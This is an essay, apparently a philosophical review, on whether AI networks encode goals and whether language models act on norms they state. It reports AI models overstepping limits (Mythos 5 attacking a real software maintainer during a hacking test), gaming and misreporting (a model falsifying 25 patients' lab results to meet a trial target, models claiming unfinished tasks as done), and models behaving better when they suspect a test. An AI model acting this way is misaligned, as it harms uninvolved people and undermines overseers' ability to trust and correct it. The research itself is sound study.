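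They also found that training can produce a model that does respond to what it believes about rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. For a version from late in the run, the copy trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

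The experiment is like teaching a hungry rat that a different lever now brings the food. The late version's behaviour followed the new belief, which is good evidence that a representation of the grader's preferences helps to move the model. But the experiment does not show that a separate part of the network holds the goal of satisfying the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that their measure cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Turner was right that training with reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward, but it can produce something close to one.

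### Three tests for an encoded goal

For a network, the definition of an explicitly encoded goal gives three tests:

- Researchers can read the goal out of the network's internal activity.
- The network uses what they have read when it chooses actions.
- Changing that state alone redirects the network towards a different goal.

A thermostat passes all three only if it has a dial.

Researchers usually test what a network encodes by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. A probe can succeed by using information that the network itself never uses.

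Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that under 1% of the units in a layer of a language model can be used to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will solve a problem. These predictions are about as accurate as those made from the whole layer. To test whether the model relies on such units, they switched off the most predictive 1% in a single layer. One model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, on average across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6% when they switched off random units. Switching off the predictive units hardly changed the model's recall of facts in the one layer where they tested it.

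They call this evidence preliminary, partly because these units may simply have unusually large activity. Even if the model does use them, they encode an estimate of how well it is likely to do, which differs from a goal just as a runner's estimate of her chances differs from her wish to win. Switching them off makes the model worse at mathematics but does not give it a different goal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps. This makes the third test more demanding. If researchers have really changed a network's goal, the network should find suitable means to the new goal in many situations, not just make one different move.

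Abel and Ho also explain why it would be a mistake to look for particular reward numbers. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, can leave an agent's preferences unchanged. Some standards also don't fit into ordinary reward functions. Suppose a mouse passes through two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and the standard is that it should turn the same way in both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The two acceptable patterns earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the two unacceptable patterns earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable patterns cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Yet a mouse could be firmly disposed to turn the same way twice. A network may therefore still have a goal even if researchers find no reward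 function inside it.

### Editing where the cheese is

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose training resembled the example of the mouse that turns right. Earlier researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese in a five-by-five region at the top right. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 new mazes and recorded which way the network went where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network went to the cheese in about 71% of the mazes. They could predict which way it went with 82% accuracy from three distances. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the route.

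About halfway through the network are 128 "channels", each a grid of values laid out like a map of the maze. In eleven of them, the high values tracked the cheese's position. When the team replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, it changed in only 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 values at this stage often made the network head towards the corresponding part of the maze. But this didn't always work, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

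Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. Researchers can read the channels, and the network uses them. But they seem to represent where the cheese is, and editing them gives the network something like a false belief about the cheese's location. A rat misled into running down the wrong passage still wants food. To change the goal, one would have to make the network avoid the cheese or look for something else, while leaving the represented location alone.

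Direction of fit also suggests that the channels work more like a belief than a desire. Their values change when someone moves the cheese, as a belief about its location should. A desire for the mouse to be at the cheese would persist while the mouse was somewhere else, and would tend to make it move. The network's attraction to the corner is harder still to locate. It may be just a general tendency to head up and to the right, spread across many weights.

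### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. At every step, the model received a text map of a grid and instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The map had symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position and the goal. The model reasoned in writing and then chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the team made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

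The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular maps looked. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

The team then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Other grids had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

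Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described what keys were for even when there was no door. Either way, something besides the assigned goal was affecting the moves. We cannot tell from the detours whether the model had a second goal of collecting keys or mistakenly treated the key as a means to the assigned goal.

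The team trained probes on the model's internal activity just before and just after it reasoned. Given the coordinates of a square, each probe classified it as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside a smaller grid. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, was right 39.1% of the time, so the information seems to be encoded in a form that such sums do not capture. The better probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even on the largest grids. Its overall accuracy was 75% before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards.

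Decoding the goal square's position with a probe shows that the model has something like a belief about where the square is, but not that it wants to reach the square. The same probe also locates the agent and, less reliably, the walls, and we would not infer from this that the model wants to reach the walls. A model instructed to avoid the goal square would presumably represent the square's position too.

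The team also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been good ones on the decoded map, which could mean that the model was pursuing the goal with an imprecise representation of the grid. But over all moves, the real grid fitted the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probe evidently missed some of the information the model used.

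Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves together from the model's activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activity was more informative. Using it, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, while independent random guesses would succeed in about 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because an agent crossing a room often repeats the same move. Still, the model's activity before reasoning seems to contain a rough plan, which reasoning replaces with clearer information about the next move.

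Finally, Arghal and colleagues copied activity from a run in which the agent or the goal square was elsewhere. Copying it into one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying it into every layer at once did change the move, if they copied the activity for the grid itself or for the position just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it a different grid. So the goal's location can be read from the model's activity, but they did not find a small part of that activity that they could change by itself. They also did not try to change what the model was aiming for. A more direct experiment would keep the grid the same, tell the model to reach the key instead of the goal square, and look for a state that changed with the instruction.

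Some of the same researchers tried again to control this model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They first added patterns of activity associated with particular moves. The model then made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they added a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activity in one layer over the last dozen words or word fragments of the model's reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. A probe could easily read how settled the decision was there, so being able to read a state did not give the team control over what the model did.

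Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Okcu and colleagues took reasoning from one decision and attached it to the grid from another. On average, the model then gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed its preferred move when the model's confidence was below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 0.95.

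The text that the model writes while reasoning is therefore the best candidate here for an encoded plan. People can read it, the model uses it, and editing it changes the move. But neither this text nor the information the model has always determines the move. In three cases, the model chose a direction that it correctly identified as blocked when the team asked separately. This could be a failure to act on a belief, but it is hard to say what the model valued. The team's estimate of its values predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning.

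### Plans without a separate goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of its rules. For each square, they trained one probe to read whether the network would next step onto it, and from which direction, and another to read whether the network would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the probes' readings formed routes, which the network extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time before its first move.

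The team then made puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added patterns from the probes to the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would start on. The network walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% with random patterns. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% with random ones. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already reported that editing such a network's plan changes its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces these plans to particular channels, which directly represent moves in the near or more distant future.

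This is much stronger evidence than the grid-world probes provide, because the edits had a specific and lasting effect. But they changed the network's plan without changing its goal. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the puzzle by the longer route, so it was still putting boxes on targets. Perhaps no separate state represents that boxes should be on targets. The goal may be built into how the network plans, since it extends plans backwards from the targets. A thermostat without a dial similarly has its set temperature built into its response.

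A network that always pursues one goal may gain nothing from encoding that goal separately, but doing so is more likely to help a network trained to pursue many. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the network receives a goal as part of its input and has to act on it. The third test is easy to apply here because experimenters can change the goal and leave everything else the same. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes such an agent, which heads for places whose internal representation resembles that of the goal, even when a shorter path leads straight to the goal. So a network can encode a goal explicitly and still pursue something slightly different from what its trainers meant. Language models that take instructions in words are also trained to pursue many goals, which is a reason to expect separable states in them, though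 Arghal and colleagues' experiments did not look for such states directly.

### Measuring a goal from behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that requires no access to a network's internal activity. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Their measure compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a certain goal with some competence to one that assumes it acts at random.

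Suppose that cheese appears equally often on the left and on the right, and that a mouse turns towards it 90% of the time. Give getting the cheese a value of 1 and missing it a value of −1. The prediction based on the goal is that the mouse will turn towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β stands for competence. If β is 0, the mouse turns at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the cheese. The value that best predicts this mouse is about 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.9. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual turns, minus the logarithm for a coin toss:

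0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that turned away from the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.53 bits, the same as one that turned towards it 90% of the time, because the position of the cheese predicts their behaviour equally well.

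Doubling all the values does not change a system's score on this measure, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. The score is lower when a goal is so easy to reach that many ways of acting would succeed, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal.

However, the measure cannot show that a goal is explicitly encoded, because two thermostats that behave identically get the same score whether or not they have dials. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer counts a system's own actions as the outcome, any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. If a mouse's actions affect whether it gets the cheese only by affecting whether it reaches a certain square, the mouse will score at least as highly for reaching that square as for getting the cheese, so the measure may not reveal which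 of the two is only a means.

It also applies only to situations where someone has observed the system. In the maze network's training, the cheese was always near the top right, so a goal of reaching the cheese and a goal of reaching that region would have predicted the network's behaviour almost equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that understanding a network's internal workings could help identify goals that persist when circumstances change.

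### Goals outside the network

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. In their example, a mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all of these goals. Adding a second mouse makes the first one's goal even harder to identify. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have no interest in it, or it may be misleading a competitor.

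Further experiments can rule out some of these possibilities. One could feed the mouse beforehand or replace the cheese with another food, much as Adams and Dickinson made one of two foods unpleasant. No finite number of tests would leave only one possible description, but this is also true of people. If Dora wants the owner to have his wallet back, we may not know whether she would be satisfied if it came back without its photographs, but we can still be sure that she isn't after the reward.

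Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside networks because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a single code for a goal that a probe could recognise in any network. But Mini and Bush and their colleagues looked at the activity of one network at a time, and their edits did not depend on other networks using the same code. Sorting points into groups is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, since the network takes no further steps towards anything.

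The most interesting argument is that a goal need not be wholly inside an agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. These examples show that we sometimes need to know about an agent's surroundings to say what its goal is, but something inside the agent may still steer it. If the mouse ran to a piece of yellow plastic as eagerly as to cheese, a representation of something yellow would explain its behaviour better than a representation of cheese, and the goal of finding cheese might be only the trainer's.

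Research on mice gives a stronger reason to think that a goal need not be represented. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracks a mouse's progress through a task, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that the mouse does not need to represent the goal. An agent could know that it is halfway through a familiar sequence, and what to do next, without representing where the sequence ends. The devaluation experiments suggest that rats sometimes represent the outcome, so rodents may pursue goals with or without representing them.

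In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers aims to go beyond finding out what information a network contains and interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot or wanting it to be cooler. He imagines a log that would record a system's attitudes as they change. Each entry would need both a content and an attitude, and probes are much better at identifying the content than the attitude. If a probe finds the content "the agent is on the goal square", the network might be registering this as true, predicting it, or aiming at it.

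Researchers can use direction of fit to identify the attitude by checking whether the state changes or persists when the agent leaves the square. The result is a fact about the network and does not depend on who observes it. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an agent can pursue a goal without a state that behaves like a desire for it, and that observers have some freedom in describing what it pursues. But experiments can determine whether a particular network has such a state.

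Whether a network encodes its goal also affects what its trainers can do if the goal is unwanted. If they find a state that sets the goal, they may be able to correct the goal directly by changing that state. If the maze network's tendency to go to the corner is spread through its weights, they may have to retrain it with the cheese placed elsewhere, so that going to the corner brings no reward.

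## Whether an AI model that states a norm is moved by it

When asked whether a finder may keep a lost wallet, a current language model will usually answer no and explain why. If that answer expresses a moral judgement and internalism is true, the model must have at least some inclination to act accordingly. An externalist will ask what else in the model could motivate it to do so.

Philosophers discussed a version of this question before any machine could talk about norms. They asked whether a machine that became far more intelligent than people would come to recognize what is right, and whether doing so would change how it acted.

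### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals like two axes at right angles. He gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a machine might be better than any human at science and strategy and still use everything it knew to count sand.

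Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to his thesis. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

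The Humean theory of motivation supports the thesis. If no belief can move an agent or produce a new desire by itself, the sand-counter could learn everything there is to know and still care only about sand. Internalism seems to threaten it:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which acts are right.
2. Necessarily, whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to do what is right.

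Suppose the sand-counter could reach more sand by demolishing a seaside town. According to this argument, it would be motivated to spare the town once it was intelligent enough to see that it ought to. But present-day internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh, so the machine might be reluctant and demolish the town anyway. Even a faint moral motivation would make a difference when the main goal did not settle what to do. For example, if two beaches had equally many grains and people lived on only one, the machine would start with the other.

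Bostrom makes a similar point about strength. He says his thesis does not depend on the Humean theory, because an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Great intelligence also might not bring those motivating beliefs with it, and someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

He also considers the possibility that some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. He replies that an agent could be excellent at finding means to its ends and still lack a faculty that this understanding requires. He compares such an agent to Derek Parfit's imagined man, who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

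### Which kinds of internalism would matter

The forms of internalism that philosophers defend have quite different consequences for the sand-counter.

| Form of internalism | If the sand-counter judges that it ought to spare the town |
|---|---|
| Simple | It has some motivation to spare the town |
| Conditional on rationality (Smith) | It has some motivation, or its attitudes conflict |
| Deferred to the community | It may have none, if such judgements motivate others |
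| About the label "moral judgement" (Tresan) | It has some motivation, but only because we would not otherwise call its belief a moral judgement |
| Conditional on moral perceptiveness (McDowell) | It spares the town if it sees the situation as a virtuous person does |

Only the simple version directly supports the second premise in the sense the argument needs. Many defenders of that version are non-cognitivists, whose view helps Bostrom. If judging that one ought to spare the town is a desire-like attitude, an agent could learn any number of facts without making that judgement. Internalism threatens the orthogonality thesis only if moral judgements are beliefs that intelligence would lead an agent to form. To rule out the demolition, the resulting motivation would also have to be stronger than the machine's interest in sand.

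Smith's version raises a harder question, because a tendency to remove conflicts among one's attitudes looks like part of being intelligent. If a machine had this tendency and believed that any fully rational agent would want to spare the town, it should acquire that desire. Bostrom can reply that planning well requires only some kinds of coherence. A machine would plan badly if its beliefs about the tides contradicted each other, but it might plan very well while ignoring its own opinion about what rational agents want.

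Some critics take a broadly Kantian view, on which morality follows from rationality, so a fully rational machine would be moral whatever goal its makers gave it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue more narrowly that people who warn about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could surpass us concerns general intelligence, which presumably includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at finding means. The complaint is fair against any argument that switches between the two senses. However, reflecting on a goal need not lead an agent to give it up, and a machine with only the narrower skill could still do a great deal of damage.

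The guise of the good gives the critics a better argument. On that view, to want to count sand is to represent counting sand as good in some way. If that representation is false, an agent that is good at correcting its mistakes should eventually correct it and stop wanting to count sand. This argument assumes moral realism and a disputed theory of desire, and it applies only to goals that an agent represents as good. A thermostat without a dial has no belief about warmth that better evidence could change, and an intelligent machine might similarly have its goal built into the way it plans. For the same reason, the argument would not apply to Bostrom's alien system, which has nothing that corresponds to belief or desire.

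### What language models say and what they choose

Language models are not superintelligent sand-counters, but researchers can compare what they say about norms with what they do.

The simplest studies test both a model's stated values and its choices by asking it questions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) gave seven models two tasks. In one, the model rated how far it agreed with a value, such as loyalty or social power, in a particular setting, such as work in India. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Combining 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values gave 7,392 comparisons for each model. The choices went against the stated values in 14% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other five models in between.

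Part of this gap may come from the materials. Annotators from the relevant cultures rated 88% of a sample of the written actions correct. In one mismatch, a model rejected social power at work in India but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding people to deadlines. Someone can disapprove of wanting power over others and still think that managers should set deadlines. Choosing a description of an action, like ticking "I would return the wallet" on a form, is also more like making another statement than like acting.

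*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models state with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios. It reports that the gap between the two persists even when models reason explicitly before writing. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than correcting the reasoning. We would expect this if a model can reason its way to a principle without the principle controlling what it writes next, just as the mind Yudkowsky imagines could conclude that an act was fuzzle without doing it.

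*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on tasks in a simulated computer system. In each of the 40 scenarios, the instructions set ethical or legal limits and a performance target that created pressure to break them. In one scenario, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. The records contained 55 patients, but 25 of them had a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided that these results might be data entry errors, although nothing suggested that they were, and replaced all 25 with lower numbers.

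Four of the twelve models also scored the runs, though none scored its own. Grok 4.20 deliberately broke the limits in 62.8% of its runs, and most of the models did so in at least a quarter of theirs. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, which shows that such a gap is not inevitable. With only 40 scenarios, however, its true rate could be as high as about 9%.

Li and colleagues then asked the models about their own conduct. Seven of the eleven models that had broken the limits judged at least 82% of those runs unethical. This is better evidence of a gap between judgement and action than choices between written options, because the models were condemning acts they had carried out. But they gave these verdicts afterwards, and at the time Minimax-M2.7 described what it was doing as correcting errors. A person who acts on a convenient rationalisation and later rejects it has not necessarily acted against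 a judgement made at the time.

Some apparent gaps between stating a norm and acting on it are mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that discusses the "knowing–doing gap", describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers worked with models that could send emails and run programs. Several models reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. If a model wrongly believed it had finished, its report doesn't show that it was unmoved by a norm against lying.

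### The AISI experiments

The most informative experiments followed a real incident. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The test environment was connected to the internet, and Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

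During the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it was simply mistaken, we would learn little about norms from the case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the situation with better information. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools so that it could not hurt anyone, or asked it questions about the situation.

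When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its assignment. Its attack rate did not change as clarifications were added, and with all 16 it still went on attacking in all 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in six of the seven models they compared, but its size depended on the question. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only three models clearly attacked in circumstances where they answered correctly.

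The team also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the number of runs in which Mythos 5 attacked fell from 25 to 3 out of 25. The researchers were concerned that it still attacked at all, but the drop shows that Mythos 5 responded to at least one norm. A direct prohibition usually stopped it, although facts that made the attack harmful by its own account did not.

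### Judging without being moved

An externalist can take these results at face value. On this reading, Mythos 5 judges that the attack would harm a real person and is out of bounds, but the judgement does not move it. It has a strong desire, or something that works like one, to finish the task and no comparable desire to avoid harm. It would then be an amoralist about harm to the maintainer, although not about explicit orders.

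One difficulty is that no single run contains both the judgement and the attack. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same summary, then had one answer a question while the other continued the task. Between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so many of the copies that attacked may never have considered that harm. Simple internalism says that an agent is motivated by the judgements it makes, which doesn't imply that it is motivated by every judgement it would make if asked.

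The externalist can reply that we credit people with beliefs they are not thinking about. While he was landing the plane, Captain Sullenberger knew there were passengers behind him. But he would have known this without being asked, whereas a question may lead a language model to work out an answer it had not reached before. To meet this objection, researchers could ask the model the question in the middle of a task, keep its answer in its context and see whether it then continued the task.

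Another difficulty is that "This would harm a real person" is a factual claim, which someone could accept without judging the act wrong. The models' statements that the attack was outside their assignment come closer to a normative judgement, but a rule about the scope of a test need not be a moral rule. The verdicts in the study by Li and colleagues were explicitly ethical, so they fit the philosophical question better, although the models gave them later.

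### Only reporting what others call wrong

Internalists can reply that someone who calls an act wrong may only be reporting what other people call wrong (the inverted-commas reply). This is more plausible for a language model than for most human amoralists, since the model learned to use moral words by predicting what people write. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that such systems only simulate moral agency. He holds that they lack genuine understanding and human-like intentions, and that their explanations may have little to do with how they reached their answers. If he is right, Mythos 5 makes no moral judgements, so it cannot be a case of moral judgement without motivation.

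This reply covers too much, because it also applies to Opus 4.7, which learned moral words from human writing too and kept to the limits in all 80 of its runs. If we say that Opus 4.7 judges and Mythos 5 only reports, and our only reason is that Opus 4.7 behaved well, we are using behaviour to decide what counts as a judgement. No gap between judgement and behaviour could then count against internalism. If neither model judges, internalism does not apply to language models, and we still have to explain why Opus 4.7 acts on the norms it states and Mythos 5 does not.

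A rival explanation is that a model may not notice what matters until a question draws attention to it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared six models with people who were not experts in ethics. On twelve short moral stories from earlier research, 590 assessors rated the models as good as or better than the human respondents on every measure, even though the researchers had picked the best human response to each story. When the team wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

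A long hacking exercise contains many irrelevant details. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm someone, they picked out the relevant fact for it. This explanation fits McDowell's view that much of virtue lies in seeing which fact about a situation calls for action. It also helps explain why a prohibition worked better than information, since a model given a prohibition does not have to notice the relevant fact itself. It does not explain the runs in which a model did think about harm and then continued.

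In those runs, the models often added that the people or systems involved were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments for this conclusion. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The team found no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. When the researchers repeatedly asked Mythos 5 about this during the runs with 16 clarifications, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated the longer it had been working, although the evidence did not support this. They call this "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

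An agent with no inclination to avoid harming people would not need an excuse for harming them, so the bad arguments are some evidence that the norm influenced Mythos 5, though not enough to stop it. Internalists who allow that stronger desires can outweigh moral motivation could accept this. But a model might also produce excuses because human writing is full of them, or because graders liked answers with a justification. The evidence is better for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a replication of a different incident, Anthropic found that they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. This suggests that their beliefs about whether real people could get hurt affected what they did. The environment was in fact simulated, so they may simply have recognized this.

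### Holding back for the wrong reason

A model may conform to a norm without being guided by it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack somebody outside their assignment. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. Judged by results, GPT-5.5 did best of these three. But when it held back, it mostly wrote about practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 is like Kant's merchant, who is honest only as long as honesty is profitable. If what the models write reflects what moves them, we should expect GPT-5.5 to change its behaviour sooner than Opus 5 if an attack became easier.

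A model might also follow a norm because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and attacked much less. They may have become more concerned about harm, or better at recognising tests. In the second case, they would be more like Victor, who returns the wallet because there is a reward.

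### Written principles and rewarded behaviour

Developers who want a model to follow a norm can reward it for behaving as the norm requires. They can also teach it the norm in words, so that it can recall the norm and reason from it. The difference matters most in situations that training did not cover.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for declining to recommend doses of dangerous medicines. If every such request in training mentions a medicine by name, the model could learn to decline when a mistake might injure someone, or to decline whenever a medicine comes up. Both habits earn the same reward, but a model with the second would refuse to answer a student who asks who discovered penicillin. The same problem arises when an agent is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, because it could learn to go to the cheese or to the corner. A written principle that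 mentions injury favours the first habit over the second, but only if the model uses the principle.

A trainer can also use a principle to shape a model that may not represent it, as an archer aims an arrow. In the method that Anthropic published in 2022 as "constitutional AI", a model criticised and revised its answers using written principles, and a model applying such principles later graded answers for reinforcement learning. The finished model learned from the results but did not need to be able to recite the principles. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to know and understand the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026, which includes reasons for most of its guidance. The company worries about new situations, where a model trained to follow a narrow rule even when the rule helps nobody may apply a broader lesson, for instance that it should protect itself at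 the user's expense.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, also trains the principle into the model. Researchers gave a model requests together with the relevant safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. They kept the best examples, removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on what was left, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using scores from a grader that could read the policy.

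OpenAI reported that the method made models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model given safety training only in plain English also coped well with requests in other languages and in code. The researchers also tested each stage separately. A model with only the reward stage did better than one with no safety training, but worse than one with both stages. Of these results, this comes closest to comparing rewarding behaviour alone with also teaching a principle. It favours teaching the principle, but not decisively, because the model with both stages also had more training and more examples of good answers to copy.

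In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method to a rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or lying about having done so. In test situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% afterwards for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The trained models often cited the principles in their reasoning. However, they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models were more cautious when they recognised a test.

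The incident at AISI is a reminder that, on a long task, a model may not follow principles it can state. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult, many-step work, though they lacked the training details needed to settle this. Training a model to discuss principles gives it practice at discussing them. If it rarely has to apply them when they stand in the way of finishing a job, there is no obvious reason for it to become good at that. Carroll's Tortoise could also state the rule he declined to apply. Training on principles therefore still needs examples or rewards that connect them to action.

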